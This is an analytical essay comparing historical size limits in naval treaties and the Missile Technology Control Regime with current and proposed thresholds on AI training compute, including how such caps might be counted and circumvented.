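By early 1938 there were persistent reports that Japan was building battleships above 35,000 tons. On 5 February the British, American and French ambassadors in Tokyo asked for assurances that it was not. The British note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), set a deadline of 20 February. If Japan did not give the requested information and assurances by then, Britain would have to assume that Japan was building such ships or had authorized them.

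Japan refused on 12 February. It was not a party to the treaty, and it argued that exchanging information would do little for disarmament without limits on total tonnage. Japanese naval circles also said that a country with a weaker fleet needed secrecy, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. Around the end of the month, Japan's ambassador in London asked on his own initiative what assurances would be enough. The Foreign Office suggested that Japan state that it was not building oversized ships and had no present intention of doing so, give maximum tonnages and gun calibers, and promise to warn of any change (Johnson, *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*). British officials were not hopeful, and no assurances followed.

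The American government still had to decide which clause to use, and *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* describes the disagreement. The navy wanted to act alone under Article 25 and lift the limits for every type of ship. Davis wanted to act with Britain and lift them only for the ships the United States meant to build. He also thought the government could not certify that Japan had authorized or begun an oversized ship, as Article 25 required. He preferred Article 26, although it did not lift the limits on size for the rest of the treaty.

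On 1 March 1938, France told its treaty partners that it could not establish with certainty that Japan was building beyond the limits. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship over the limits. Soon afterwards he agreed to use Article 25 anyway, and proposed to say that Japan's refusal to disclose its plans left the treaty powers "no alternative" but to accept the reports (Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*). Japan was in fact building beyond the limits, having started the 64,000-ton Yamato in November 1937. Hull's reasoning was weaker than his conclusion, however, because a country that was building legal ships but kept all its plans secret would also have refused.

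### From 35,000 tons to 45,000

Britain and the United States gave formal notice on 31 March 1938, which began the three months of consultation. The United States at first wanted no new maximum because it did not know how large the Japanese ships were. Britain and France opposed this when the three governments met on 12 April (Kennedy, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*). France feared that without a limit the European navies would build larger battleships and then larger ships of other types. Admiral Chatfield, by then head of the British navy, and his colleagues insisted that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none.

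Britain also had agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union limiting ship size, so its decision to raise the limit would affect more than its quarrel with Japan. Joseph Maiolo's *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933–39* (1998) argues that British admirals valued such limits because they encouraged rivals to build conventional fleets while Britain was rebuilding its own. That helps explain why the admirals worked so hard for a limit they expected to be too high.

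The British based their figure on ship design. In March they told an American officer that about 42,000 tons would make a well-balanced ship with nine 16-inch guns, and that the next logical step was about 47,000 tons with twelve, according to a telegram quoted in an FBI file at The Black Vault. Early in May the United States offered 45,000 tons as the lowest figure it could accept. When Britain asked for less, Hull replied that the American figure came from "careful study of our needs", and that the alternative was complete freedom for each power.

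The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and kept the maximum gun size at 16 inches. Britain signed a similar protocol with Germany the same day. Duff Cooper, the British navy minister, told Parliament that 45,000 tons was higher than Britain had wanted but was the lowest figure the parties could agree on (Hansard (1938)). He added that Britain did not intend for now to build any battleship above 40,000 tons, and hoped the other European navies would do the same.

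Britain kept to its own figure when it designed its next battleships, the Lion class. It began two in 1939, but the war stopped their construction. The United States designed its Iowa class to 45,000 tons. In July 1939, three months after renouncing its agreement with Britain, Germany started a battleship designed to displace more than 50,000 tons.

### Did the clauses save the limits?

The escalator clauses did not destroy the naval system. Japan gave notice under the Washington treaty's ordinary exit clause eighteen months before any country used an escalator clause. A clause like the one of 1930 would not have satisfied Japan, because proportionate increases would have preserved the ratio Japan wanted to end.

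In 1938 the escalator clause helped the parties keep the treaty's other limits when they raised the one for battleships, much as Davis had wanted. Britain, for example, went on building cruisers to the 8,000-ton limit. Without an escalator, the three powers would have had to stay at 35,000 tons while Japan built far larger ships, or break the treaty. They might also have refused to sign a treaty without a way out. But the new battleship limit of 45,000 tons did little to restrain the United States, which had chosen the number to suit its own needs. The main restraint below that was Britain's voluntary limit of 40,000 tons.

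The fixed expiry date probably did more harm than the escalators. The three largest navies started only two battleships between the signing of the Washington treaty and the end of 1936. In 1937 they started seven, of which five were British, one American and one Japanese. The treaties therefore delayed some battleships rather than preventing them, although a pause of almost fifteen years was still a considerable saving.

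Historians disagree about whether the treaty system was worth having. Robert Kaufman, in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), argues that it harmed the democracies, which let their navies decline while Japan built up its own. The United States did stay well below several of its limits for years. But if Congress would not have paid for a much larger fleet anyway, as Andrade concludes, the treaties were only partly to blame.

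Emily Goldman argues in *Sunken Treaties* (1994) that the Washington treaty worked because it came with a wider political settlement in the Pacific, and that the later conferences failed when they tried to limit ships without one. Her argument explains Japan's withdrawal better than any defect in the clauses. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933, and by 1934 its navy was planning for war with the United States, which the treaty's ratio had been designed to make unattractive.

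## How the missile threshold was rewritten, from 1993 to the drone rules

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has no expiry date and no escalator clause. Its members can amend the rules only by consensus, but each government decides how to apply them. They have kept the Category I thresholds at a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range since 1987. In 1993 they added a test of the buyer's intentions, and since 2020 the United States has reinterpreted the rules so that it can sell more drones.

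### Payloads lighter than a nuclear warhead

The founders had set the 500 kg limit to match the weight of a crude nuclear warhead. A missile that cannot carry that much cannot deliver such a warhead, so for nuclear weapons, missiles above the limit are distinctly more dangerous than those below it.

Biological weapons have no comparable threshold. According to *The Proliferation of Delivery Systems*, a 1993 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, tens of kilograms of agent could in theory cause as many casualties in a city as a nuclear weapon, if the attacker spread it as effectively as possible. Chemical weapons do less damage with less agent, so a payload limit has some effect on them, but the danger does not jump at 500 kg. A missile that delivers 400 kg of nerve agent is roughly four-fifths as dangerous as one that delivers 500 kg.

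This gap became clear after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors learned that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for a variety of missiles, as Spector recounts. During the war, Iraq fired Scud missiles at cities in Israel and Saudi Arabia, after its engineers had extended their range from 300 km to about 600. The existing thresholds already covered the ordinary Scud, which could carry about 1,000 kg for 300 km.

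The members began to revise the guidelines at a meeting in Washington in November 1991. They agreed in July 1992 to cover delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons and adopted the new text on 7 January 1993, according to a British minister's statement in Hansard (1993).

MTCR members could have lowered the payload limit instead, but a limit low enough to cover missiles capable of carrying chemical or biological weapons would also have covered battlefield rockets and short-range antiship missiles, which members routinely sold abroad. *MTCR Targets Biological, Chemical-Capable Missiles* (Dybvik, 1993) reports that State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said virtually every rocket or drone could carry some weapon of mass destruction, because chemical and biological weapons are "small and light".

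### The 1993 guidelines

The MTCR guidelines originally aimed to reduce the risk of nuclear proliferation. The revised version aims to limit the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by controlling exports that could help deliver them.

The new rules, like the old ones, leave out manned aircraft, which was a large omission. OTA found that every country then suspected of having or seeking weapons of mass destruction had military aircraft it could adapt to deliver them. Those aircraft typically carried 2,000 to 4,000 kg and could spread chemical and biological agents over an area better than ballistic missiles could.

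Until 1993, the strong presumption of denial applied only to Category I. The 1993 text extended it to cases where the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use an item for weapons of mass destruction. In those cases it covers everything on the regime's list and any missile, listed or not. The government must base its judgement on "all available, persuasive information" and consider factors such as the buyer's missile and space programs and any assurances the buyer has given.

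The members also added Item 19 to the list, covering complete rockets and drones that can fly at least 300 km but fall outside Category I, however little they carry. Item 20 covers the rocket stages and engines of such systems. Item 19 belongs to Category II, so OTA's study overstated the rule by calling it another presumption of denial.

| What the missile can do | Rule of 1987 | Rule since 1993, ordinary buyer | Rule since 1993, buyer judged to want it for weapons of mass destruction |
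|---|---|---|---|
| Carry 500 kg for 300 km | Presumed denied | Presumed denied | Presumed denied |
| Carry 200 kg for 400 km, but not 500 kg for 300 km | Not listed as a complete missile | Case-by-case review | Presumed denied |
| Carry 200 kg for 100 km | Not listed as a complete missile | Not listed as a complete missile | Presumed denied |

Case-by-case review seldom ends in refusal. In the 2002 fiscal year, the US Commerce Department approved 775 applications to export missile-related items with civilian uses and denied 93. This is partly because companies rarely apply for a license they expect the government to refuse, so the number of denials understates the rule's effect.

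### Judging a buyer's intentions

After 1993 the regime had two independent rules, one based on what a missile could do and the other on its purpose. Speier, who had spent ten years of his government career on the regime, describes the rules in similar terms in *Prepared Statement by Richard Speier Before the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (1997).

The rule on intentions has a clear advantage over a numerical threshold because nobody can design a missile to fall just below it. A manufacturer can escape Category I by shortening a missile's range to 280 km, but the presumption of denial still applies if the buyer is known to want the missile for chemical warheads.

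A test based on the buyer's intent is also much harder to apply. The Arms Control Association calls the assessment that members now had to make "more difficult and subjective". An exporter can calculate range and payload from the design, but a government judging intent needs intelligence about a foreign military that has good reason to hide its plans. Two governments could assess the same sale of short-range rockets and disagree about whether the buyer wanted them as battlefield weapons or as a way to deliver nerve gas.

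Even the required level of suspicion was unclear. The guidelines apply when a government judges that the buyer intends the missile for such weapons. Boucher told reporters it was enough for shared information to indicate that a missile "might be intended" for them. A cautious exporter could use Boucher's standard to refuse most sales to a suspect country, while an exporter that wanted the business could follow the written guidelines and approve nearly all of them.

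Ozga complained in 1994 that members applied the guidelines inconsistently and that parts of them were vague. She wanted a binding agreement with narrowly worded rules and a way to settle disputes over their meaning. The intent rule was the sort of rule she wanted members to tighten, but her complaint doesn't show that it had made matters worse, because she was writing about the regime as a whole and only a year after the change.

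The members have one way to make their judgements more consistent, though it helps only after one of them has refused an export. The refusing government notifies the others, and they agree not to make the same sale themselves.

Members later extended the idea of intent to ordinary goods by adding "catch-all" provisions in 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. Under these provisions, an exporter may need a license for an unlisted item if it knows that the buyer wants the item for a missile program of concern. These cases are hard to prove because investigators must establish what the exporter knew.

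GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found a gap in the American version of this rule. It cited a man in New Zealand who was trying to build a cruise missile from parts that needed no license. According to the Arms Control Association, Commerce Department official Matthew Borman replied that his engineers doubted such a missile would work. The department also warned against burdening trade. A broad catch-all rule makes every seller of engines or navigation equipment partly responsible for judging its customers.

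Vagueness explains only part of the regime's trouble with enforcement, though. In his 1997 testimony, Speier listed press and official reports of Russian exports. Several of these exports broke the numerical rule, which could be applied without guessing at a buyer's intentions. Someone in Russia had sent Armenia 24 to 32 Scuds and eight launchers in 1996, a year after Russia joined the regime. Israeli officials said that Russia was helping Iran to produce a missile with a range of about 2,000 km.

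Speier warned that he could not vouch for the reports and that the Russian government might not have approved all of the exports. The numerical threshold made a breach easier to recognize, but the other members could do little in either case. The regime had no procedure for expelling a member, and American sanctions did not apply to exports that a member government had approved.

Most of the evidence that the regime restrained anyone also concerns the numerical rule. Nearly all the successes Spector lists involve missiles or space launchers in Category I. There is no comparable list of sales that the intent rule prevented. But members keep their discussions secret, so refusals to sell small missiles might never have become public.

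### South Korea's limits

The United States also reached agreements with its ally South Korea that limited the range and payload of South Korean missiles. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces most of the changes to those limits.

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
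| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg |
| 2017 | 800 km | none |
| 2021 | none | none |

The 1979 limit followed a South Korean missile test in 1978. CSIS dates the increase to 300 km to 1997, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 2001 and describes it as a concession to bring South Korea into the regime. American policy required new members without recognized nuclear-weapon status to give up Category I missiles. The United States had already made an exception for Ukraine, which kept its Scuds when it joined in 1998, and India later kept its missiles too.

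The 800 km limit of 2012 let South Korean missiles reach all of North Korea. Removing the payload limit in 2017 allowed South Korea to build missiles with much heavier conventional warheads, which suit deeply buried targets. After that, the remaining range limit had little to do with the threat the original numbers were meant to address, since South Korea has no nuclear weapons.

CSIS calls the gradual loosening a practical necessity. That is fair, because North Korea had never accepted any limit and its missiles kept improving, much as Japan's battleships had improved outside the naval treaties. The limits still held South Korea to short ranges for more than thirty years. They were also easy to revise because only two governments had to agree, while changing the MTCR's text requires the consent of all 35 members.

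### Drones slower than 800 km an hour

The regime's list has always treated large drones as missiles. The American Reaper, a propeller-driven drone used for surveillance and air strikes, can carry about 1,700 kg and has a range of about 1,850 km, so it falls well inside Category I, although it is slow and easy to shoot down.

From 2017 the United States proposed relaxing the rules for drones. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) gives the government's account. Christopher Ford was then the assistant secretary of state in charge of the subject. The main proposal, of March 2018, would have kept the old numbers and added a third. Members would have treated a Category I drone as Category II if its maximum speed was below 800 km an hour, unless it was a cruise missile.

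American officials argued for the speed limit at five meetings of technical experts and two full meetings of the members. They revised the proposal several times but never got consensus. Ford blamed "foot-dragging by some" members and hinted that he meant Russia. In July 2020 the United States adopted the speed limit as national policy.

The 800 km an hour line separates most propeller drones from fast cruise missiles. A Reaper flies at less than 500 km an hour and a Tomahawk cruise missile at almost 900. Under the new policy, American officials would consider each sale of a slower drone on its merits. They would still refuse to export factories for Category I drones, or any drone they judged the buyer intended for weapons of mass destruction. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the change was partly meant to increase sales.

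Ford held that none of this departed from the guidelines. He argued that a presumption of denial is not a ban and, like the presumption of innocence, must be possible to overcome. The guidelines also leave each decision to the exporting government's "sole and sovereign" judgement. He was right that they permit exceptions, but for Category I exports they do so only on "rare occasions". The United States had in effect set itself a new threshold with a standing policy for every drone below a certain speed, and it is hard to describe such a policy as a rare occasion.

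Speed is a sensible measure of how well a drone can carry a nuclear weapon through air defenses, but a worse one for the chemical and biological weapons that the members added in 1993. A slow aircraft can spread a biological agent over a city at least as well as a fast one, and OTA had considered aircraft and cruise missiles better suited to such attacks than ballistic missiles. For slow drones, the United States now relied on its judgement of the buyer, without the numerical threshold to support it.

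### From missiles to aircraft

In January 2025 the Biden administration took a different approach, based on the buyer. It gave officials more discretion to approve missile and drone exports to certain partners, case by case. CSIS notes that the strong presumption of denial and the ban on exporting factories remained. Months later, it was unclear whether officials had made much use of the new discretion.

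On 15 September 2025 the Trump administration went further, but only for drones. The State Department announced that it would review exports of certain drones as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, without the strong presumption of denial. The MTCR has never covered manned aircraft, so this change exempted these drones from the threshold entirely, whereas the 2020 policy had kept them in the regime's second category.

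In arms talks with the Soviet Union in 1978–79, before the MTCR existed, American officials suggested putting ballistic missiles at the top of a list of "weapons of ill repute" that deserved special restrictions. The founders of the MTCR likewise grouped missiles and drones with the nuclear weapons they might carry. The 2025 policy instead groups some drones with ordinary military equipment.

The MTCR guidelines, which all members share, have not changed to match and still contain the presumption of denial for Category I and the test of intent. The United States was still trying to increase its drone exports in August 2026, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026).

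### The case for reform

Ford mainly argued that the old rule cost members sales without keeping large drones from buyers. If members refused to sell, buyers would turn to suppliers outside the regime, such as China, which would ask fewer questions and attach fewer conditions. He also thought that a rule based on fixed technical numbers was bound to become outdated. Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* goes further and calls the inclusion of drones counterproductive to the regime's purpose.

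Tom Karako, writing for CSIS, applies the same reasoning to missiles. He wants to replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close American allies, and to help them build missile factories. He argues that allies need conventional missiles to deter Russia and China, and that without them some might want nuclear weapons. The trade-off rule had also obstructed sales of defensive missiles, because a buyer could in principle turn an interceptor's rocket into an offensive weapon.

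His example of Ukraine's drones is weaker than it looks. He writes that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktars rather than American drones in February 2022 because of the regime's restrictions. But Turkey is also a member, and it could sell Ukraine the Bayraktar TB2 because the drone carries only about 150 kg, which keeps it well short of Category I. American companies were free to compete with a drone of that size. The case shows a market growing below the threshold more than it shows outsiders taking over.

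### What the regime slowed or stopped

The best argument for keeping the presumption of denial is the record of the 1990s. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended their joint Condor II missile project in 1990. Taiwan dropped a satellite launcher that could have served as a missile, Brazil ended two missile programs, and South Africa gave up its ballistic missile and the related space launcher. Several Eastern European countries destroyed Category I missiles, some partly to improve their chances of joining the regime.

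Spector, who thinks well of the regime, accepts that other events helped in nearly every case. Governments changed, the Soviet Union collapsed, and some countries gave up the nuclear programs that their missiles would have served. He credits the regime with giving diplomats a standard to press for when such events made agreement possible. That seems about right. In South Africa, the 500 kg and 300 km threshold gave American negotiators a specific demand to make, though the MTCR did not cause the country's political transition.

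The record on China and Pakistan is less clear. Spector lists China's 1992 decision not to transfer M-9 and M-11 missiles to Pakistan as a success, while Ozga credits the regime only with delaying those sales. The Arms Control Association describes China as a key contributor to Pakistan's missile program.

OTA predicted in 1993 that export controls could slow the spread of missiles with ranges above 1,000 km but not stop it. India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have all since deployed such missiles. Cruise missiles have spread more widely. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) counts 23 states with them, up from three in 1987. That figure is poor evidence about the threshold, because it includes regime members that built their own and does not separate missiles above the Category I line from those below it.

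Even Karako says the presumption of denial "did tremendous good" against Scud-type missiles. He and the regime's defenders disagree mainly about whether the presumption can still work now that Iran and North Korea export missiles themselves.

### Whether exceptions weaken restraint

Opponents of loosening the rules answer that each exception makes it harder to ask others for restraint. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that some observers want to keep the standards because they are widely regarded as effective. The United States once objected when France and Britain chose a favorable way to measure the range of a cruise missile for the Emirates, and it would find that objection harder to make after choosing a favorable reading of the rules for its own drones.

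Ford's own account gives this argument some support. He wrote that responsible governments outside the regime treat it as a standard and look to its members' example. If so, a looser example should influence them too. The regime's list is also used for more than its members' own exports. The UN Security Council has used it to define which missile goods countries may not send to Iran and North Korea.

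There is little sign so far that others have abandoned their controls in response. China announced new rules for drone exports on 19 October 2026, effective 18 November. Exporters need a license for drones, engines and autopilots with specified characteristics, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports that the government tightened controls on some riskier items and eased procedures for products now in wide civilian use.

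The Chinese rules use measures that the MTCR's founders did not, including a drone's endurance and its capacity to spray aerosols. A drone that flies for three hours at 100 km an hour covers 300 km, so endurance can be a proxy for range. The aerosol measure addresses chemical and biological attack more directly than payload does. These numbers are trigger thresholds, since the commerce ministry says it will approve applications that meet its requirements.

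## What a ceiling on AI training compute would count

The training compute figures in European Union and California law are trigger thresholds, like the numbers in China's drone rules. Caps on training compute exist only in draft agreements by researchers and campaigners. The most detailed draft would ban even training runs far smaller than those that produced today's leading models.

### The legal triggers in late 2026

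Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also do extra testing and reporting, assess and reduce serious risks, and secure the model against theft.

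According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can avoid these duties by showing that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also impose them on a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it is as capable as the most advanced models. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

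France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to changing it, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). An open letter that November urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' compute declarations, since the strictest duties depend on them (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

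California's threshold is ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later training by the same developer. Their developers must report serious safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish their safety plans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) traces the same number to President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and to an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

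### Drafts of a real cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development, possession and use of AI models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulating those trained with at least 10²¹. GPT-4, trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, was already on sale, so governments that signed would have had to order its withdrawal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the most detailed draft. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the paper by Scher and colleagues in conference proceedings in July 2026. It sets these limits:

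- Developers may train freely up to 10²² FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must submit their code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Nobody may train above 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.
- Nobody may add more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training to a finished model.
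- Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The middle band is stricter than a trigger threshold because either country's inspectors can block a run, by refusing it or by not responding. *Article IV*, an earlier companion version on the book website If Anyone Builds It, treats a run as approved if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline.

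Other proposals set different thresholds. Tolga Bilge's treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues review, would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI, a campaign group, would regulate training from 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Law or proposal | Threshold for duties or approval (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| California | 10²⁶ | none |
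| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | none |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | depends on tests |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Miotti | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ |

Scher and colleagues, unlike Miotti, would let people keep using models that already exceed the cap. They counted between 50 and 100 of these in mid-2025, many of which anyone could download. The 1922 treaty likewise let Britain keep the oversized Hood, and its limits on rebuilding old battleships resemble the draft's limit on post-training. That limit is 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the compute originally used to train DeepSeek-V3. Under the EU's looser rules, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

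### Sixteen chips for two years

The drafters chose the limit on chips to fit the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If it achieves half of that, which the drafters call optimistic but realistic, it does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and sixteen of them do 1.6 × 10¹⁶:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

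With 16-bit numbers and 40% of top speed, the same chips would need 18 days to reach the approval threshold and five years to reach the cap. The owner of an undeclared group of this size could therefore cross the threshold easily. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. The version of the treaty in *Article II* of *If Anyone Builds It* notes that sixteen is twice the number the book called clearly safe.

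A data center with ten thousand H100s could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so the draft also requires inspectors to monitor declared chips.

By the usual rule of thumb, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a model with 17 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost at about a million dollars. The approval threshold would affect much smaller projects. In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) estimated that eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters each took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. All eight would have needed American and Chinese approval under the draft, though none would have exceeded the cap.

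Several downloadable models released in 2025 were already above the cap. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Public estimates put that year's largest training run at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the cap. The leading American companies do not publish figures for their 2026 models. If the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as they had until 2024, they now exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, more than a thousand times the cap.

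The older caps made much smaller cuts. The 35,000-ton limit was about 15% below the Hood's tonnage. The 150-kiloton limit was about a thirtieth of the yield of the largest American underground test, in 1971. But a model's abilities grow much more slowly than its training compute, so a thousandfold cut in compute would not make a model a thousand times less capable.

### Why the drafters count compute

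Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but they fear that tests of a finished model would come too late, because a dangerous one might be impossible to contain. MIRI adapts its case for compute from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. The study's reasons are that compute is linked to capability, it is easy to estimate in advance, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost, so a threshold falls mainly on the richest developers.

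The number is low out of caution, because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It expects an agreement to take a year or two to come into effect, by which time better methods would get more out of 10²⁴ FLOP. It also admits that the number is a gamble, because 10²⁴ FLOP might already be enough to produce a dangerous system with the methods that exist by then.

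Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests and the Washington Naval Treaty as precedents. They argue that the test limit at least somewhat hindered the development of larger warheads, as a compute cap would hinder the development of more capable models. They also argue that the naval treaty, which made countries scrap dozens of capital ships, supports setting a limit below what already exists.

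The drafters say that precedents show such rules are feasible but do not show that they will work, and that caution is justified. The 150-kiloton limit on tests did not stop the United States from fielding new warheads with yields well above it. The 1922 naval treaty led to scrapping because it limited each navy's total tonnage, not because it limited the size of each ship. The AI draft does not limit total training compute, so a company with approval could train any number of models just below 10²⁴ FLOP.

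### Which operations count

A model's compute total depends on the counting rule, just as a battleship's tonnage depended on the rule that excluded its fuel. Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and chips process shorter numbers faster. Miotti defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers mostly train with shorter numbers, so on a literal reading his cap would have left out most of their operations. If officials had instead converted operations by length, four 8-bit operations would have counted as one 32-bit operation, and a developer could have performed 4 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations within the limit.

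Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations counts as 10²⁴. If equivalence is proportional to bit length, the same number of 32-bit operations counts as 2 × 10²⁴. The European Commission's guidelines count all operations equally. California's law explicitly includes operations on whole numbers, so a developer cannot get around the law by giving up floating-point arithmetic.

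Developers also need to estimate the total, either by counting six FLOP per parameter per token or by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the result is accurate to within 30%, so a run reported at 8 × 10²³ FLOP might have taken 1.04 × 10²⁴. That error matters little for a trigger, because a developer who estimates cautiously risks only extra paperwork. A cap would need a rule for how far a measurement must exceed the limit to prove a violation, and the two governments never agreed on one for nuclear tests.

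### Compute spent outside the training run

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two FLOP per parameter per token, but training on the selected tenth takes only 6 × 10²² FLOP.

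Under the EU guidelines, the developer must count all the compute used to generate the training data, including text it later discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible. The total is then about 2.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Their draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, which does not clearly include generating the data beforehand. If data generation is excluded, the run counts as 6 × 10²² FLOP and is legal with approval. Inspectors could still refuse it, because the list of approved methods covers ways of generating data.

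The EU exemption for public data is practical because nobody can reliably tell synthetic text on the internet from other text. Under a cap, though, it would let a developer exclude most of its compute from the count by publishing its synthetic data first.

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger "parent" model. The EU guidelines do not count the compute that trained the parent. This is reasonable for a trigger, because otherwise even a tiny model could inherit a huge total and the duties that come with it. Excluding the parent's compute would be riskier under the MIRI draft, which leaves dozens of powerful older models in use. A developer could stay within the cap while training a new model to copy the abilities of an older one that took hundreds of times as much compute.

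Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes very little computation. The EU guidelines add up the compute behind all the merged models, so combining two models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each produces one counted at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. Averaging may not meet the MIRI draft's definition of training, in which case a developer could legally merge two permitted models of 9 × 10²³ FLOP each. The 1990 nuclear protocol closed a similar gap by adding the yields of explosions set off close together.

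Training in stages raises the same problem. EU law applies to the cumulative total, while the MIRI draft limits "any" training run and "any" post-training run. Read literally, the draft would let a developer repeatedly add 9 × 10²² FLOP to a model if inspectors approved each round. Rounds of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would not need approval, and sixteen H100s could finish one in less than a week. A cumulative limit on each model would be simple to add, and MIRI accepts that the definitions need more work.

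### Runs split across sites

Splitting a training run between buildings does not reduce its FLOP count, but it could keep each group of chips below the declaration limit. One hundred groups of sixteen H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if the slow connections between them caused no delay. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on a task over any network. Ordinary internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits a second, so home computers do not become a cluster just by being online.

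Scher and colleagues also limit the memory of an undeclared group of chips to that of sixteen H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. The companion treaty has no such limit. When a training run is split across sites, each site usually needs room for all or a large part of the model, so less memory makes such runs harder. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an owner could keep only nine H200s without declaring them. These rules define a violation clearly, but MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find groups this small.

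### Objections and replies

Critics say that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points to training methods that keep a model's accuracy while using much less computation. Its main example, from image recognition, is weak evidence about general-purpose models, but MIRI accepts that better data and methods can outweigh a difference in compute. MIRI replies that the agreement would also restrict research into better methods, which would keep the relationship between compute and capability steadier. The cap therefore depends on a second restriction that is much more intrusive and harder to define than the cap itself.

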